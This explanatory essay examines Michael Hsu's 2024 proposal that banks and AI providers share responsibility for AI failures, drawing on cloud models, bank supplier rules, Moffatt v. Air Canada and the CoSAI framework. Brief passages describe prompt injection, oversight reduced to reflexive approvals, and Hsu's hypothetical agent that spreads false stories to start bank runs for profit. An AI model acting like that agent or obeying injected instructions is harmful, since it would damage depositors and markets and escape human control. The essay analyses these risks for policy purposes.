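# Michael Hsu's proposal for shared responsibility when AI fails in banking

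## Hsu's office, the rules for bank suppliers and the cloud model

In June 2024 Michael Hsu, then acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks, proposed that companies that supply AI and companies that use it should share responsibility when it fails. He borrowed the idea from cloud computing, where under a "shared responsibility model" the supplier handles some security and operating tasks and the customer handles the rest. In *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability*, Hsu (2024) argued that the companies most able to fix an AI system carry little responsibility for what it does, and that regulators and industry could work out a similar model for AI.

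Here, a deployer is a company, such as a bank or an airline, that uses an AI system with its customers or staff. An AI provider, which Hsu often calls an "AI platform", develops the model or offers it to others as a service.

The proposal takes up about three pages of a thirteen-page text, which mostly covers other ways AI might disturb the financial system. Hsu released the text alongside a livestreamed talk, according to the OCC's *Acting Comptroller Discusses Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (2024). The text had no legal force, and he never followed it with a full list of who should do what.

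### Hsu and the OCC

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) is a bureau of the US Treasury that charters and supervises national banks and federal savings associations. It examines them for financial soundness, fair treatment of customers and compliance with the law. It has no general authority over AI companies, so Hsu could put pressure on banks to accept his proposed division of responsibility but had to rely mostly on persuasion with AI companies.

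He ran the agency as Acting Comptroller, without Senate confirmation, from 10 May 2021 to 10 February 2025, according to Central Banking's *Michael Hsu*. The post also gave him a seat on the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), where US financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. FSOC hosted the June 2024 conference. Before becoming Acting Comptroller, he had spent most of his career in bank supervision. He oversaw large investment banks at the Securities and Exchange Commission, worked at the Treasury during the 2008 crisis, and later led the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. His argument reflects this background and relies on derivatives before 2008 as an example of growth outpacing controls.

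Five of his statements matter for what follows:

- **4 April 2024.** Hsu (2024), in *Elevating Fairness, 2024*, suggested a three-way split of the losses from fraud in which AI plays a part.
- **6 June 2024.** He set out the shared responsibility proposal.
- **6 December 2024.** In a statement released by the OCC (2024), he endorsed FSOC's annual report and its recommendations. He named AI among its topics and did not mention shared responsibility.
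- **18 September 2025.** In an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), he wrote that whether or how the cloud model might apply to AI "warrants consideration".
- **22 April 2026.** In a podcast interview, which StationLM's *Banks Can't Wait on AI, Former OCC Chief Hsu Says* (2026) transcribes, he said that AI is a model, a piece of software and a third-party service all at once, and that banks go wrong when they manage it as only one of these.

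Hsu's wording in September 2025 was more tentative than in June 2024. He was by then writing as a private citizen, and his main concern had shifted to whether banks' existing ways of managing risk fit AI at all.

His current work affects how to read his later statements. A speaker biography for OSFF London, a 2026 conference on open-source software in finance, lists him as a policy adviser to the payments company Stripe and to Anthropic, which develops AI models and sells access to them. He also co-chairs the financial services working group of ML Commons, a nonprofit that develops AI safety benchmarks, holds fellowships at Cambridge Judge Business School and the Aspen Institute, and is a venture partner at Core Innovation Capital. An April 2026 biography, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Michael Hsu*, mentions that he advises companies and startups but doesn't name them, and neither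 page gives a start date for the Anthropic role. He made the proposal while in office, but a shared responsibility model would assign duties to companies like Anthropic, and in the April 2026 interview he recommended its published constitution for its Claude models.

### What a bank owes for its suppliers

A US bank that hires another company to do part of its work remains accountable to its regulators for that work. Hsu did not cite this rule in the June remarks, but any division of responsibility for AI in banking would have to be consistent with it.

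The current statement of the rule is the guidance on third-party relationships that the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the OCC jointly issued in June 2023, while Hsu led the OCC. It describes third-party risk management, which means using checks, contracts and monitoring to control the risks a bank takes by relying on outside suppliers. The guidance covers a relationship from planning through due diligence and selection, contract negotiation and ongoing monitoring to termination (regreport.info, 2023).

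A regional bank that needs outside technology to accept mortgage applications online would first decide what it needs and what could go wrong. It would then look into the supplier's finances and security, negotiate terms such as access to audit reports and prompt notice of incidents, monitor the supplier's performance, and keep a plan for ending the contract. If the system then loses applicants' files, the OCC's examiners will question the bank, and blaming the supplier will not be a sufficient answer.

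A bank also remains responsible for managing risk when it pays someone else to vet its suppliers. In May 2024 the agencies published a guide to supplier risk for community banks, which warned that a bank in this position "cannot abrogate its responsibility to employ effective risk-management practices" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, 2024). Small banks had reason to want such a guide. Michelle Bowman, then a Federal Reserve governor, had refused to support the 2023 guidance, noting that the Fed's earlier version had come with practical aids.

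Statutes and regulations require a bank to operate safely and obey the law. Guidance of this kind describes how supervisors think a bank can meet those obligations when it relies on others, but it does not bind the bank the way a regulation does. In 2026 the agencies are rewriting the guidance without changing the obligations.

In May 2026 four trade groups made joint recommendations on third-party risk management in the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026). On 11 September the three agencies and the credit union regulator proposed a replacement for the 2023 guidance, which the agencies consider too detailed, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The proposal drops the 2023 lists of factors to consider in contracts and monitoring. Banks would concentrate on relationships whose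 disruption could cause material financial harm or a non-trivial breach of the law, and examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk.

Two of the changes could matter for AI. The first would let a bank decide that other factors make up for a young technology company's inability to share some of the information the bank requests. The law firm describes this as a concession to financial technology partners, but the same reasoning would presumably help a bank that wants to use a model whose provider will not disclose how the model was trained. The second recognises consortia and standard-setting organisations as ways to manage supplier risk, which would let banks share some of the work of checking a supplier they all use.

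Morrison Foerster, a law firm, reads the proposal as keeping banks liable for what their service providers do when carrying out regulated banking activities. The agencies have extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December 2026. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the bank regulators will rescind the 2023 guidance when they finalise its replacement, so the 2023 guidance still stands in early December 2026.

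### How cloud providers and their customers divide the work

A company that uses cloud computing rents computing power, storage or software over the internet instead of running its own. The shared responsibility model divides the upkeep between the company and its cloud provider according to how much the company rents. Hsu illustrated the model with a chart from the General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's purchasing. The chart covers three kinds of service, and the regional bank with its online mortgage applications could choose any of them.

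If the bank rents infrastructure, the provider runs the data centre. It guards the building, keeps the power on, replaces broken hardware, and maintains the software that divides one physical computer into many virtual ones. The bank receives what is effectively an empty machine. The bank installs the operating system and applies the security patches, and is at fault if the system is left unpatched. It also builds the mortgage application, decides who may log in, and looks after the applicants' data.

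If the bank rents a platform, the provider also takes over the operating system and supporting software such as the database engine. The bank writes and uploads its mortgage software. It no longer has to patch the systems underneath, but it is still responsible for flaws in its own code and for logins that admit the wrong people.

With finished software, the bank subscribes to a mortgage application system that the provider has written and maintains. This leaves the bank with far fewer tasks, but it still decides which employees can open an applicant's file, whether they need a second proof of identity to log in, and what data goes into the system.

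| Task | Rented infrastructure | Rented platform | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security and hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system and its patches | Bank | Provider | Provider |
| Mortgage application | Bank | Bank | Provider |
| Access settings | Bank | Bank | Bank |
| Applicants' data | Bank | Bank | Bank |

The table is simplified, since providers also encrypt data and supply the tools for controlling access, and contracts differ in the details. In general, though, as the customer buys a more complete service, the provider takes over more tasks, starting with the lowest layers of the system. The customer still controls who can access the system and what it contains.

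This arrangement allocates duties, but "responsibility" can also mean accountability or liability. A duty is a task that a party is expected to carry out, such as patching an operating system. Accountability means having to answer for an outcome and fix what caused it. Liability is a legal obligation to pay for a loss. Hsu speaks of responsibility for tasks when he describes the cloud, but of who is "on the hook for outcomes" when he explains why AI needs a similar arrangement.

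Responsibility for a task, accountability to the regulator and liability for losses can fall on different parties. Suppose a bank rents a cloud platform, the provider is months late in patching the operating system, and a thief uses the gap to copy mortgage applications. The provider was responsible for patching, but the OCC will still hold the bank accountable and ask how it chose and monitored the provider and what it will now change. Who pays the applicants, if anyone does, depends on consumer and privacy law. Whether the bank can recover the money from the provider depends on their contract. Cloud contracts commonly cap the provider's liability based on the fees the customer has paid, which may be far less than the loss.

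The government chart covers only the question about the patch. A bank and an AI provider could follow the cloud model exactly and still have no agreement about who compensates a customer. Hsu seems to have recognized this, since his remarks treat enforcement and payment as a separate problem to address once the framework exists.

### The model's record in banking

Banks already had years of experience with the shared responsibility model when Hsu proposed extending it to AI. The fullest official account of that experience is the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The Financial Services Sector's Adoption of Cloud Services* (February 2023), which Hsu cited for his description of the model. The report draws on meetings with banks, cloud providers and others. Its main findings don't include counts, so they are better evidence of the kinds of problems banks had than of how common those problems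 were.

The Treasury found that many security incidents came from customers misconfiguring their cloud services, a task the model leaves to the bank. It named two causes. Banks were short of people with the right skills, and engineers' knowledge of one provider's system did not necessarily carry over to another's. The services could also be very complex to set up, and some firms reported that features occasionally worked differently from the provider's documentation. Both problems were hardest on small and medium-sized banks.

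Some banks also complained about how little information cloud providers shared. Early adopters and banks that bought cloud services on a large scale tended to be satisfied with what providers told them. Others wanted to know more about the provider's subcontractors, the software its services depended on, the results of its security tests, and what had gone wrong in past incidents. Providers replied that they restrict physical access and withhold sensitive details to protect their systems, and that they cannot easily host an inspection team from every customer. Pooled audits and certifications might meet some of the banks' needs.

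Financial firms of all sizes told the Treasury that negotiating with cloud providers was hard, and early adopters had particular trouble securing audit rights and protection against termination without notice. Larger banks had won custom terms on a limited basis. The Treasury still described financial institutions as "ultimately responsible for their own operational resilience". A small bank could therefore have to manage risks it could not fully see, under a contract it had little power to change.

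The best-known failure came in 2019, before the Treasury's study, when an intruder copied data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada from storage that Capital One, a large US bank, rented from Amazon Web Services. The intruder used a misconfigured web application firewall to obtain temporary credentials that gave access to the storage. Under the cloud model's division of responsibility, Capital One controlled the firewall settings and what those credentials could access. Amazon blamed the application's configuration and said the intruder had not breached its underlying infrastructure.

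In August 2020, nine months before Hsu took over, the OCC fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before it moved significant operations to the public cloud, and for failing to correct the weaknesses promptly. The outcome looks straightforward because the bank had the duty to manage these risks and was also the one held accountable.

It is less clear who was best able to prevent the harm. In November 2019 Amazon introduced a new version of the service that issues such temporary credentials, with added protection against this type of attack. Customers still had to configure their systems correctly, but Amazon had been able to make one dangerous mistake harder for all of them to make. This partly supports Hsu's later point about AI, that the party held responsible may not be the one best able to prevent the harm. It also suggests that the cloud model had not fully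 solved that problem in practice.

Hsu knew these difficulties first-hand. In May 2023 the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2023) launched the Cloud Executive Steering Group to deal with the gaps its study had found, and made him one of five co-chairs, along with a Treasury official, the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), and executives from PNC and Mastercard. Industry led on three of the group's six objectives, which covered good practice in managing cloud suppliers, advice on moving to the cloud, and better monitoring of cloud services. The CFPB led on sharing information between supervisors, and the Treasury led on whether regulators had enough authority over cloud providers. The OCC was responsible for establishing a common set of terms for banks and regulators.

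The first results came out on 17 July 2024, six weeks after Hsu's remarks on AI. In *US Treasury addresses effective practices for secure cloud adoption*, Moody's lists a cloud lexicon, points to consider in contracts with providers, a security implementation plan and a framework for secure implementation. The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2024) presented the package as a way to strengthen the shared responsibility model, and Hsu said that it would "clarify cloud service providers' responsibilities". But the resources were for banks to use and placed no new legal obligation on the providers.

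Rohit Chopra, the CFPB's director and another co-chair, raised two unresolved questions in his speech at the launch, *Remarks by CFPB Director Rohit Chopra*. He asked whether the large cloud providers needed stronger regulation, and whether small banks and credit unions had enough bargaining power to get their systems restored as quickly as the largest Wall Street firms.

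## Why Hsu thought unclear accountability would erode trust

Hsu's case for shared responsibility depends on a claim about trust. Banks cannot operate without it, and in the June 2024 remarks he called it "likely the limiting factor" on the use of AI more generally. He did not number his steps, but there are five:

1. AI spreads accountability thinly, which makes it easier for a company to disclaim a bad outcome.
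2. The companies most able to change what an AI system does bear little responsibility for it.
3. Faults therefore go unrepaired.
4. Customers who run into those faults lose trust.
5. Without trust, people and companies use AI less.

Hsu argued directly for the first two. The third follows from his principle that outcomes improve when the people answerable for them are also those best able to affect them. He offered little evidence about trust itself, and the one consumer survey he cited was about people's willingness to put up with extra identity checks.

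### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Hsu's main example was a small-claims case in Canada. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt used Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline's chatbot answered that a traveller could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but it also linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. An airline employee said by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt paid $794.98 (in Canadian dollars) to fly out and $845.38 to fly back, then applied for the reduced fare, and Air Canada refused. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

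Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which settles small disputes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the adjudicator, Rivers (2024), found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had not taken reasonable care to give a customer accurate information. On 14 February 2024, Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Rivers also saw no reason customers should have to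 check one part of the site against another.

The phrase "separate legal entity" was Rivers's interpretation of a defence that the airline never explained, so it is weak evidence of what anyone believed. Hsu treated it as the airline's own belief and based his account of how managers think about AI on it.

He also assumed that the chatbot ran on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to compose its own replies, and that an outside AI platform operated it. The decision supports neither assumption, as Rivers named no supplier and noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hsu dated the death to November 2023, a year too late, and by then chatbots built on language models were common. If Air Canada's chatbot chose its replies from a script, someone at the airline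 or its web contractor could have rewritten the sentence, and the case would not show a company unable to fix its own AI.

Whether or not the chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* used a language model, the airline tried to disclaim responsibility and lost. Sookman (2024) called the ruling an incremental development of law that had already dealt with pre-programmed tools. Business Law Today concluded that companies remain liable for what their AI tools do, but noted that the tribunal that decided the case is not a court. A bank has even less room to blame its supplier, because its regulators already hold it accountable for work it outsources.

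Hsu accepted that the outcome was "intuitive and straightforward", but he was interested in what a manager does next. After a mistake on a web page or by an employee, a company can find out who was at fault and stop it happening again. With an opaque chatbot that relies on several outside companies, it may not know whom to ask or what to change. On this reading, the customer knows exactly whom to claim against, but the company that pays has trouble fixing the problem. I think "accountability" is a confusing name for that difficulty.

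Liability may be less clear in other cases than it was in Moffatt's. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that, if customers challenge credit or insurance decisions in court, it may be hard in practice to establish who is ultimately liable for an AI model's decision.

### Who can repair a faulty system

Hsu thought Air Canada's ability to fix its chatbot was tiny compared with the AI platform's. But many faults lie outside the model. According to an article from the IEEE Computer Society, a model can perform as designed and still cause harm because the surrounding system feeds it bad inputs, mixes up versions or misinterprets its outputs. Without the provider's help, an airline could supply its chatbot with the current refund policy, block answers that contradict it, or send every question about bereavement fares to a member of staff.

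Some weaknesses are in the model itself. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a document or web page, and the model follows them. Hsu described this as a vulnerability in the models themselves in the April 2026 interview that StationLM transcribes. A bank can limit what a hijacked system can reach, but only the provider can make the model harder to hijack for every customer. The company best placed to act therefore depends on the fault. This weakens Hsu's general claim about AI platforms, but it is also a good reason to divide duties task by task, as the cloud model does.

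It is less clear that faults would go unrepaired. A company that pays for its chatbot's mistakes has a reason to correct them, change supplier or switch the chatbot off, and a provider that loses customers has a reason to improve its model. Air Canada noted the problem after a single complaint. Hsu argued that AI's immediate benefits push governance questions into the background, and he doubted that contracts and lawsuits would correct this. The Bank of England reports some evidence for the first point: about half of respondents to a 2024 survey of UK financial firms had only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used. This suggests that firms are adopting AI faster than they can learn to control it, but it doesn't show how often faults persist, and Hsu gave no figures.

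### A credit model that could not explain its decisions

Hsu's second case came from the chief executive of a bank that Hsu did not name. The bank's staff had used AI to reassess people the bank had refused a credit card under its standard method, and concluded that it could safely lend to a significant portion of them. But the staff could not easily explain the AI's decisions.

This matters most for the people the AI would also turn down. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to give reasons for a refusal. In September 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that the reasons must be specific and accurate, even when a lender relies on an opaque AI model. If a model combines hundreds of facts about an applicant into one score, the bank could pick "insufficient income" from a standard form when the real cause was an error in the data. The notice would be wrong, and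 the applicant might spend a year trying to earn more instead of getting the error corrected.

Nobody disputes that the bank is accountable here, and Hsu did not say that another company had supplied the model. So the case supports his worry about opaque AI but not his claim that responsibility falls on the wrong company. It is also a single anecdote, without figures for how many applicants the bank could have approved or how many would have repaid. Leaving the model unused also does harm, because creditworthy people go without credit. Hsu asked whether wider access to credit could make up for uncertain fairness, but did not answer.

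Dividing responsibility would help this bank only if a provider could supply the missing reasons. Regulators could instead limit where banks use such models. *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, considers limits on the models that banks use to calculate the capital they must hold. Regulators might confine complex AI models to certain kinds of exposure, or set a minimum for a model's result.

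### Control gates and the bank-run scenario

Hsu wanted banks to settle who is accountable before they give AI more to do. He drew on the history of electronic trading, where computers first gave traders information, then helped them trade faster, and finally traded on their own under programmed instructions. He expected AI to go through the same phases, which he called inputs, co-pilots and agents, and the risks of weak controls to rise steeply as it did.

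In lending, an AI used as an input might estimate an applicant's risk for a loan officer to consider. A co-pilot would draft the decision and the letter for the officer to approve. An agent would decide and send the letter itself.

Hsu proposed a gate, or planned pause, between phases. A bank should not move to the next phase until it has proper controls and has clearly established who is accountable. For instance, before an agent sends its first refusal, the bank might have to name the person who answers for wrongful refusals and the person who can stop the system. Hsu wanted banks to choose these points early because he concluded from derivatives and crypto that competitive pressure overwhelms any objective sense of when to slow down.

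A bank can go from using AI as a co-pilot to using it as an agent without deciding to. Hsu was warning about this by 2026. In the interview StationLM transcribes, he described coding agents that ask for approval every few seconds until the user clicks yes without reading, and he called the result "the appearance of oversight". A loan officer who approves hundreds of AI-drafted refusals a day may also be letting a nominal co-pilot act as an agent.

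Banks also have little official guidance on agentic AI. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that the federal banking agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction.

Hsu's most alarming example, which he called "uncomfortably plausible", involves an AI agent whose only goal is to maximise stock returns. It studies market history and finds that the worst crashes coincide with bank runs, that runs coincide with bad news about a bank, and that bad news spreads through viral posts. So it bets against a group of banks and spreads stories to start runs on them.

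Bank of England officials described a similar danger ten months later, writing that advanced trading models might learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely, without their human managers intending it or knowing. The speed of such a run is also believable. Stanford University's *Experts explore AI's financial impact beyond the soundbites* (2026) reports that Randal Quarles, a former Federal Reserve vice chair, told a forum that the 2023 panic at Silicon Valley Bank moved multiple times faster than any before it in US history.

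Against this, Bank of England officials saw no sign in April 2025 that autonomous AI trading models were in widespread use, and rules against market manipulation already exist. By 2026 the Bank expected the risks from advanced AI to grow, potentially rapidly. It was testing AI agents in financial markets, but the tests focus on herding, in which many agents sell at once and deepen a fall, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Herding is a different problem from an agent that sets out to cause a run.

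Hsu's gates might not stop one either, because they apply to banks, and the agent in his scenario could belong to a hedge fund or a private investor whom the OCC does not supervise. The owner might say they had asked only for good returns. A court could reject that excuse as easily as Rivers rejected Air Canada's, but the banks might have failed by then.

### Whether low trust limits the use of AI

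More people use AI than trust it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). IT Brief Australia reports that 66% of respondents used AI regularly and 46% were willing to trust it.

In banking, use of AI has also grown faster than trust in it. TD Bank surveyed 2,504 US adults in February 2026 (EMARKETER, *Banks still beat AI on consumer trust*, 2026) and found that 55% used AI to help manage their money, up from 10% a year earlier (Customer Experience Dive, 2026). That jump is probably overstated, because J.D. Power (2025) had already found in July 2025 that 51% of consumers had used AI for financial advice or information. Trust rose more slowly than use in TD Bank's data, to 62% (EMARKETER, *Gen Zers use AI, but do they trust it for banking?*). When Deloitte surveyed almost 2,600 US bank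 customers, only 46% trusted the accuracy of AI tools' banking recommendations.

Low trust has not kept people from asking AI about money, but it may well keep them from handing over control. The UK's financial conduct regulator, the FCA, found that consumers mostly use AI to summarise, explain and compare, and that they become less willing to use it as it acts more independently. Only 13% would give it real-time access to their banking and financial data. In a lending survey by PwC (2026), half of borrowers said AI had helped them make a borrowing decision, but three in four consumers wanted a human involved in approvals and closings. So Hsu's claim looks wrong when AI only informs people's decisions and more plausible when it acts for them, though what people say about agents they have never used is a poor guide to what they will do.

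The link from accountability to trust is harder to establish. The FCA's respondents did want safeguards, human oversight and accountability, and Deloitte's worried about privacy and hidden bias. But few customers would see how a bank and its AI provider had divided their duties, so the division could raise trust mainly by preventing mistakes or getting them corrected faster. There is also little sign yet that doubts about AI have spread to banks, which 85% of TD Bank's respondents trusted as a source of information.

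### From settling responsibility to fixing errors

After leaving office, Hsu paid more attention to how a bank could repair an AI system. In *AI Actionability Over Interpretability*, a working paper he announced in September 2025, Hsu (2025) proposed that banks arrange their use of AI so that they can correct errors without understanding the model's inner workings. Actionability means being able to find out why a system failed and fix it, while interpretability means tracing an answer to the parts of the model that produced it.

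A conventional risk model, in his comparison, is like a mechanical watch, which a risk manager can open to replace a broken gear. A language model has billions of interacting numerical settings and no single gear to replace. Hsu, in *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI*, recommended three ways around this:

- Chain-of-thought reasoning has the model write out its intermediate steps, so that a reviewer can look for the faulty one.
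- Chain-of-prompts scaffolding breaks a task into small instructions that the bank writes and checks. Hsu's example divides a money-laundering investigation into ten, including summarising the transaction, checking it against a list of warning signs and recommending whether to file a report. If the report is wrong, staff can find the instruction that caused the error and rewrite it.
- Agentic tracing records the decisions and actions of several AI agents working together.

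He acknowledged that a model's written reasoning may not match how it reached its answer, that chains of prompts can break down at scale, and that traces can be incomplete. The contrast in his title may also be too sharp. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability research mainly lacks the right test of success, which should be whether people can act on it.

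If Hsu is right about these techniques, they weaken his earlier argument. A bank that can trace an error to its own instructions and rewrite them has much of the power to fix mistakes that he thought Air Canada lacked. The techniques help the bank with the credit model less, because the law requires accurate reasons for refusing credit, and a plausible explanation the model made up afterwards would not be accurate.

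Hsu's view of delay also changed. In 2024 he worried most about banks adopting AI faster than they could control it. In his September 2025 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre, he wrote that waiting would at some point become imprudent, and that the point "may be now". Asked in April 2026 whether banking had reached that point, he said yes and called moving too slowly the bigger risk. He compared AI with cloud computing, where banks that waited too long were left with old systems that had become dangerous themselves. He still warned against sprinting. His role at Anthropic gives him a possible reason to favour faster adoption, although he had expressed much the same view in the 2025 essay.

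In the same interview, he put responsibility on the people who design the controls around an agent. They decide what information it can see and which tools it can use, and they make its actions traceable. "Someone's got to be responsible for that," he said, but he didn't specify whether that person should work for the bank or the AI provider.

He also seemed less hopeful that anyone would settle the question in advance. In April 2026 he urged the industry to agree on shared standards before a serious failure. At the Stanford forum a month later, he said, "We have to wait for the incident, which will happen." He expected people to work out who was responsible only after that.

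## Dividing duties between banks and AI providers

In June 2024 Hsu still hoped that companies would divide responsibility before a serious failure, but he outlined the division in only a few sentences. He split what he called the "AI stack" into three layers: infrastructure, model and application. He didn't define them, but infrastructure usually means the computers that run the system, the model is the trained system that produces answers, and the application is the product built around the model, such as a chatbot.

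Hsu said that before anyone could use the framework, people would also need to agree on the parts within each layer and the types of arrangement under which one company supplies AI to another. The government's cloud chart included both, but Hsu did not supply them for AI, so he did not name any task that should move from a bank to its provider.

Hsu suggested the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute for the detailed work. It was then a new body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with a consortium of over 280 organisations, from the largest AI platforms to academic research teams. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and refocused it on voluntary standards and national security testing. The institute seems never to have taken up his suggestion.

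Hsu's precedent for the consortium was the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has written technical standards for the internet since 1986. The comparison makes his idea look stronger than it is, because computer manufacturers had a strong reason to adopt the internet's protocols. A computer that ignores them cannot exchange data with other computers. An AI provider faces no such immediate loss if it leaves its duties vague, and may even benefit.

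### A chatbot that misstates a fee

Suppose a bank's chatbot quotes a customer a $15 fee for sending money abroad, and the bank then charges $45. Who can do something about the error depends on how the bank obtained the chatbot. The bank might have bought a finished product from a software vendor, or built its own chatbot using an interface to a model that runs on the provider's computers. Or it might run an open-weight model, which its developer lets anyone download. The division of duties below is an illustration, not Hsu's, and contracts could change parts of it.

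| Task | Finished product | Model reached through an interface | Open-weight model run by the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Vendor tests the product; bank tries questions with known answers | Provider tests the model; bank tests the whole chatbot | Bank, with help from any tests the developer published |
| Correct | Bank corrects its fee list; vendor corrects the rest | Bank corrects the fee list, instructions and software; provider corrects the model | Bank, which can also retrain the model |
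| Monitor | Vendor; bank sees what the contract allows | Bank reviews conversations; provider looks for faults across customers | Bank |
| Withdraw | Bank or vendor | Bank can switch it off; provider can retire the model | Bank |

A bank that buys a finished chatbot may have to wait for its vendor to fix a problem, and the vendor may rent the model from another company. The bank's only quick remedy is to take the chatbot off its website.

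The bank has more options when it builds the chatbot itself. Its engineers could have ordinary software look up the fee in a database and insert the figure, so that the model writes only the words around it. This would prevent most such errors without changing the model.

A bank that uses an open-weight model takes on nearly all the work. The developer can publish a better version, but it cannot repair or recall the copy on the bank's computers. One advantage for the bank is that the model it tested stays the same until the bank changes it.

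Hsu complained that the company most able to fix an AI system escapes responsibility for it. This criticism fits fairly well when a bank uses a finished product, but it hardly applies to an open-weight model, where the bank has both the responsibility and most of the power to fix the system.

### How far the cloud comparison holds

The cloud model depends on tasks that people can list and assign separately, such as installing a security patch, but responsibility for an AI error may not fall to any single party.

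In the fee example, suppose the bank's list gives the fee as $45, or $15 for premium accounts. The customer doesn't mention an account type. The bank has instructed the chatbot to keep its answers short, and the model gives the lower figure without the condition. The list is accurate, the instruction is reasonable, and the model reads most fee lists correctly. The bank could prevent a repeat by rewriting the list or the instruction, or the provider could improve the model. A chart that assigns the application to the bank and the model to the provider doesn't show which of them should act. The error may also be hard to reproduce, since generative AI can give inconsistent responses to the same question.

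The comparison with cloud computing is also weak on data, which the cloud model always makes the customer's responsibility. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned in a speech (Federal Reserve, 2025) that a generative model's answers could inadvertently include customer information. The model's behaviour would have caused such a leak, even though the bank chose what data the model could see.

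A provider can also change the model after the bank has tested it. The bank might test the model's answers to 500 questions about fees in March, and the provider might replace the model in June. Cloud providers update their systems too, but an operating system patch should leave a bank's mortgage software working as before. A new model may answer every question slightly differently, including the 500 the bank tested.

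The comparison with cloud computing is still useful. Although the Capital One breach also had more than one possible remedy, the cloud model helped show who had controlled what. But an AI version would need to assign tasks that the cloud chart lacks, such as giving notice before a model changes, keeping the old version available while customers test the new one, and keeping enough of a record to trace an error. It would also need to assign someone to lead the investigation when each company suspects the other's part of the system.

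### Published divisions of AI duties

Industry groups had begun dividing these duties before Hsu spoke. The Cloud Security Alliance published a proposed division of responsibilities for generative AI in July 2023. Microsoft has one for its Azure cloud service. The most detailed is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, which the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) approved on 26 May 2026. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the coalition's founding members, so companies that supply AI had a large part in a document that assigns duties to their customers.

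The earlier industry models use three layers: usage, application and platform. Hsu had no layer for usage, which covers what a company's staff and customers do with the system. CoSAI has five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. Its information layer matters in the fee example because Hsu's outline has no obvious place for an out-of-date fee list.

CoSAI says the earlier models recognise only two parties, leave responsibility for regulatory compliance ambiguous, and don't cover training data or the limits on AI agents. The coalition has an interest in making them look incomplete, but the ambiguity about compliance would matter to a bank. Amazon, the largest cloud provider, had not published a shared responsibility model for AI when CoSAI's framework came out.

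The coalition's central rule is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. Its worked example is a prompt injection attack that makes a chatbot reveal personal data:

- The model provider answers for how easily the model falls for such attacks and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The platform provider answers for keeping customers' systems isolated, which limits the damage.
- The application developer answers for checks on what goes into the chatbot and for controls on what it can reach.
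- The company using the chatbot answers for classifying its data, deciding which data the chatbot may use, and planning its response to incidents.

Shared responsibility suits AI better than a search for one culprit, because several controls can fail at once and each has an owner who must repair it. In the fee example, the bank could fix its instructions while the provider worked on the model.

The framework is less convincing about responsibility for the fee list itself. One of its tables assigns responsibility for the documents that a chatbot retrieves before it replies. The customer is responsible if it rents only infrastructure, the customer and provider share responsibility on a rented platform, and the application's developer is responsible if the customer buys a finished product. So if an old fee list caused the $15 answer, the vendor of a finished chatbot would apparently be responsible,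 even though only the bank knew that the fee had gone up. Elsewhere, however, the framework makes customers of finished products responsible for governing their data, so a bank would want its contract to settle who is responsible for the fee list.

Responsibility also shifts as the AI becomes more independent. CoSAI uses six levels, from systems that only give information to agents that make decisions across several fields. At the lowest two levels, the user or their organisation is responsible for what the system does. At the middle two, responsibility shifts to the application's developer, who must build the approval steps or limits. At the top two, the developer shares responsibility with the company that supplies the agent platform, and the organisation using the agent still sets the agent's boundaries.

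That shift would not change a bank's accountability to its regulator, but it could help the bank in negotiations. The framework advises customers to seek contract terms covering the decisions of the most autonomous agents, and it leaves liability and enforcement to contracts and the law.

The proposal's most practical part for banks may be a list of evidence to request. Banks would ask a model provider for documentation of training data, tests for bias, the results of simulated attacks, and a model card, which describes a model's origins, test results and intended use. Banks had struggled to get comparable information from cloud providers. A small bank could cite a standard list when requesting evidence, though the list doesn't oblige a provider to supply it.

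The framework's example for financial services is the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk, which the agencies had replaced more than five weeks before the framework appeared.

### How banks and advisers responded

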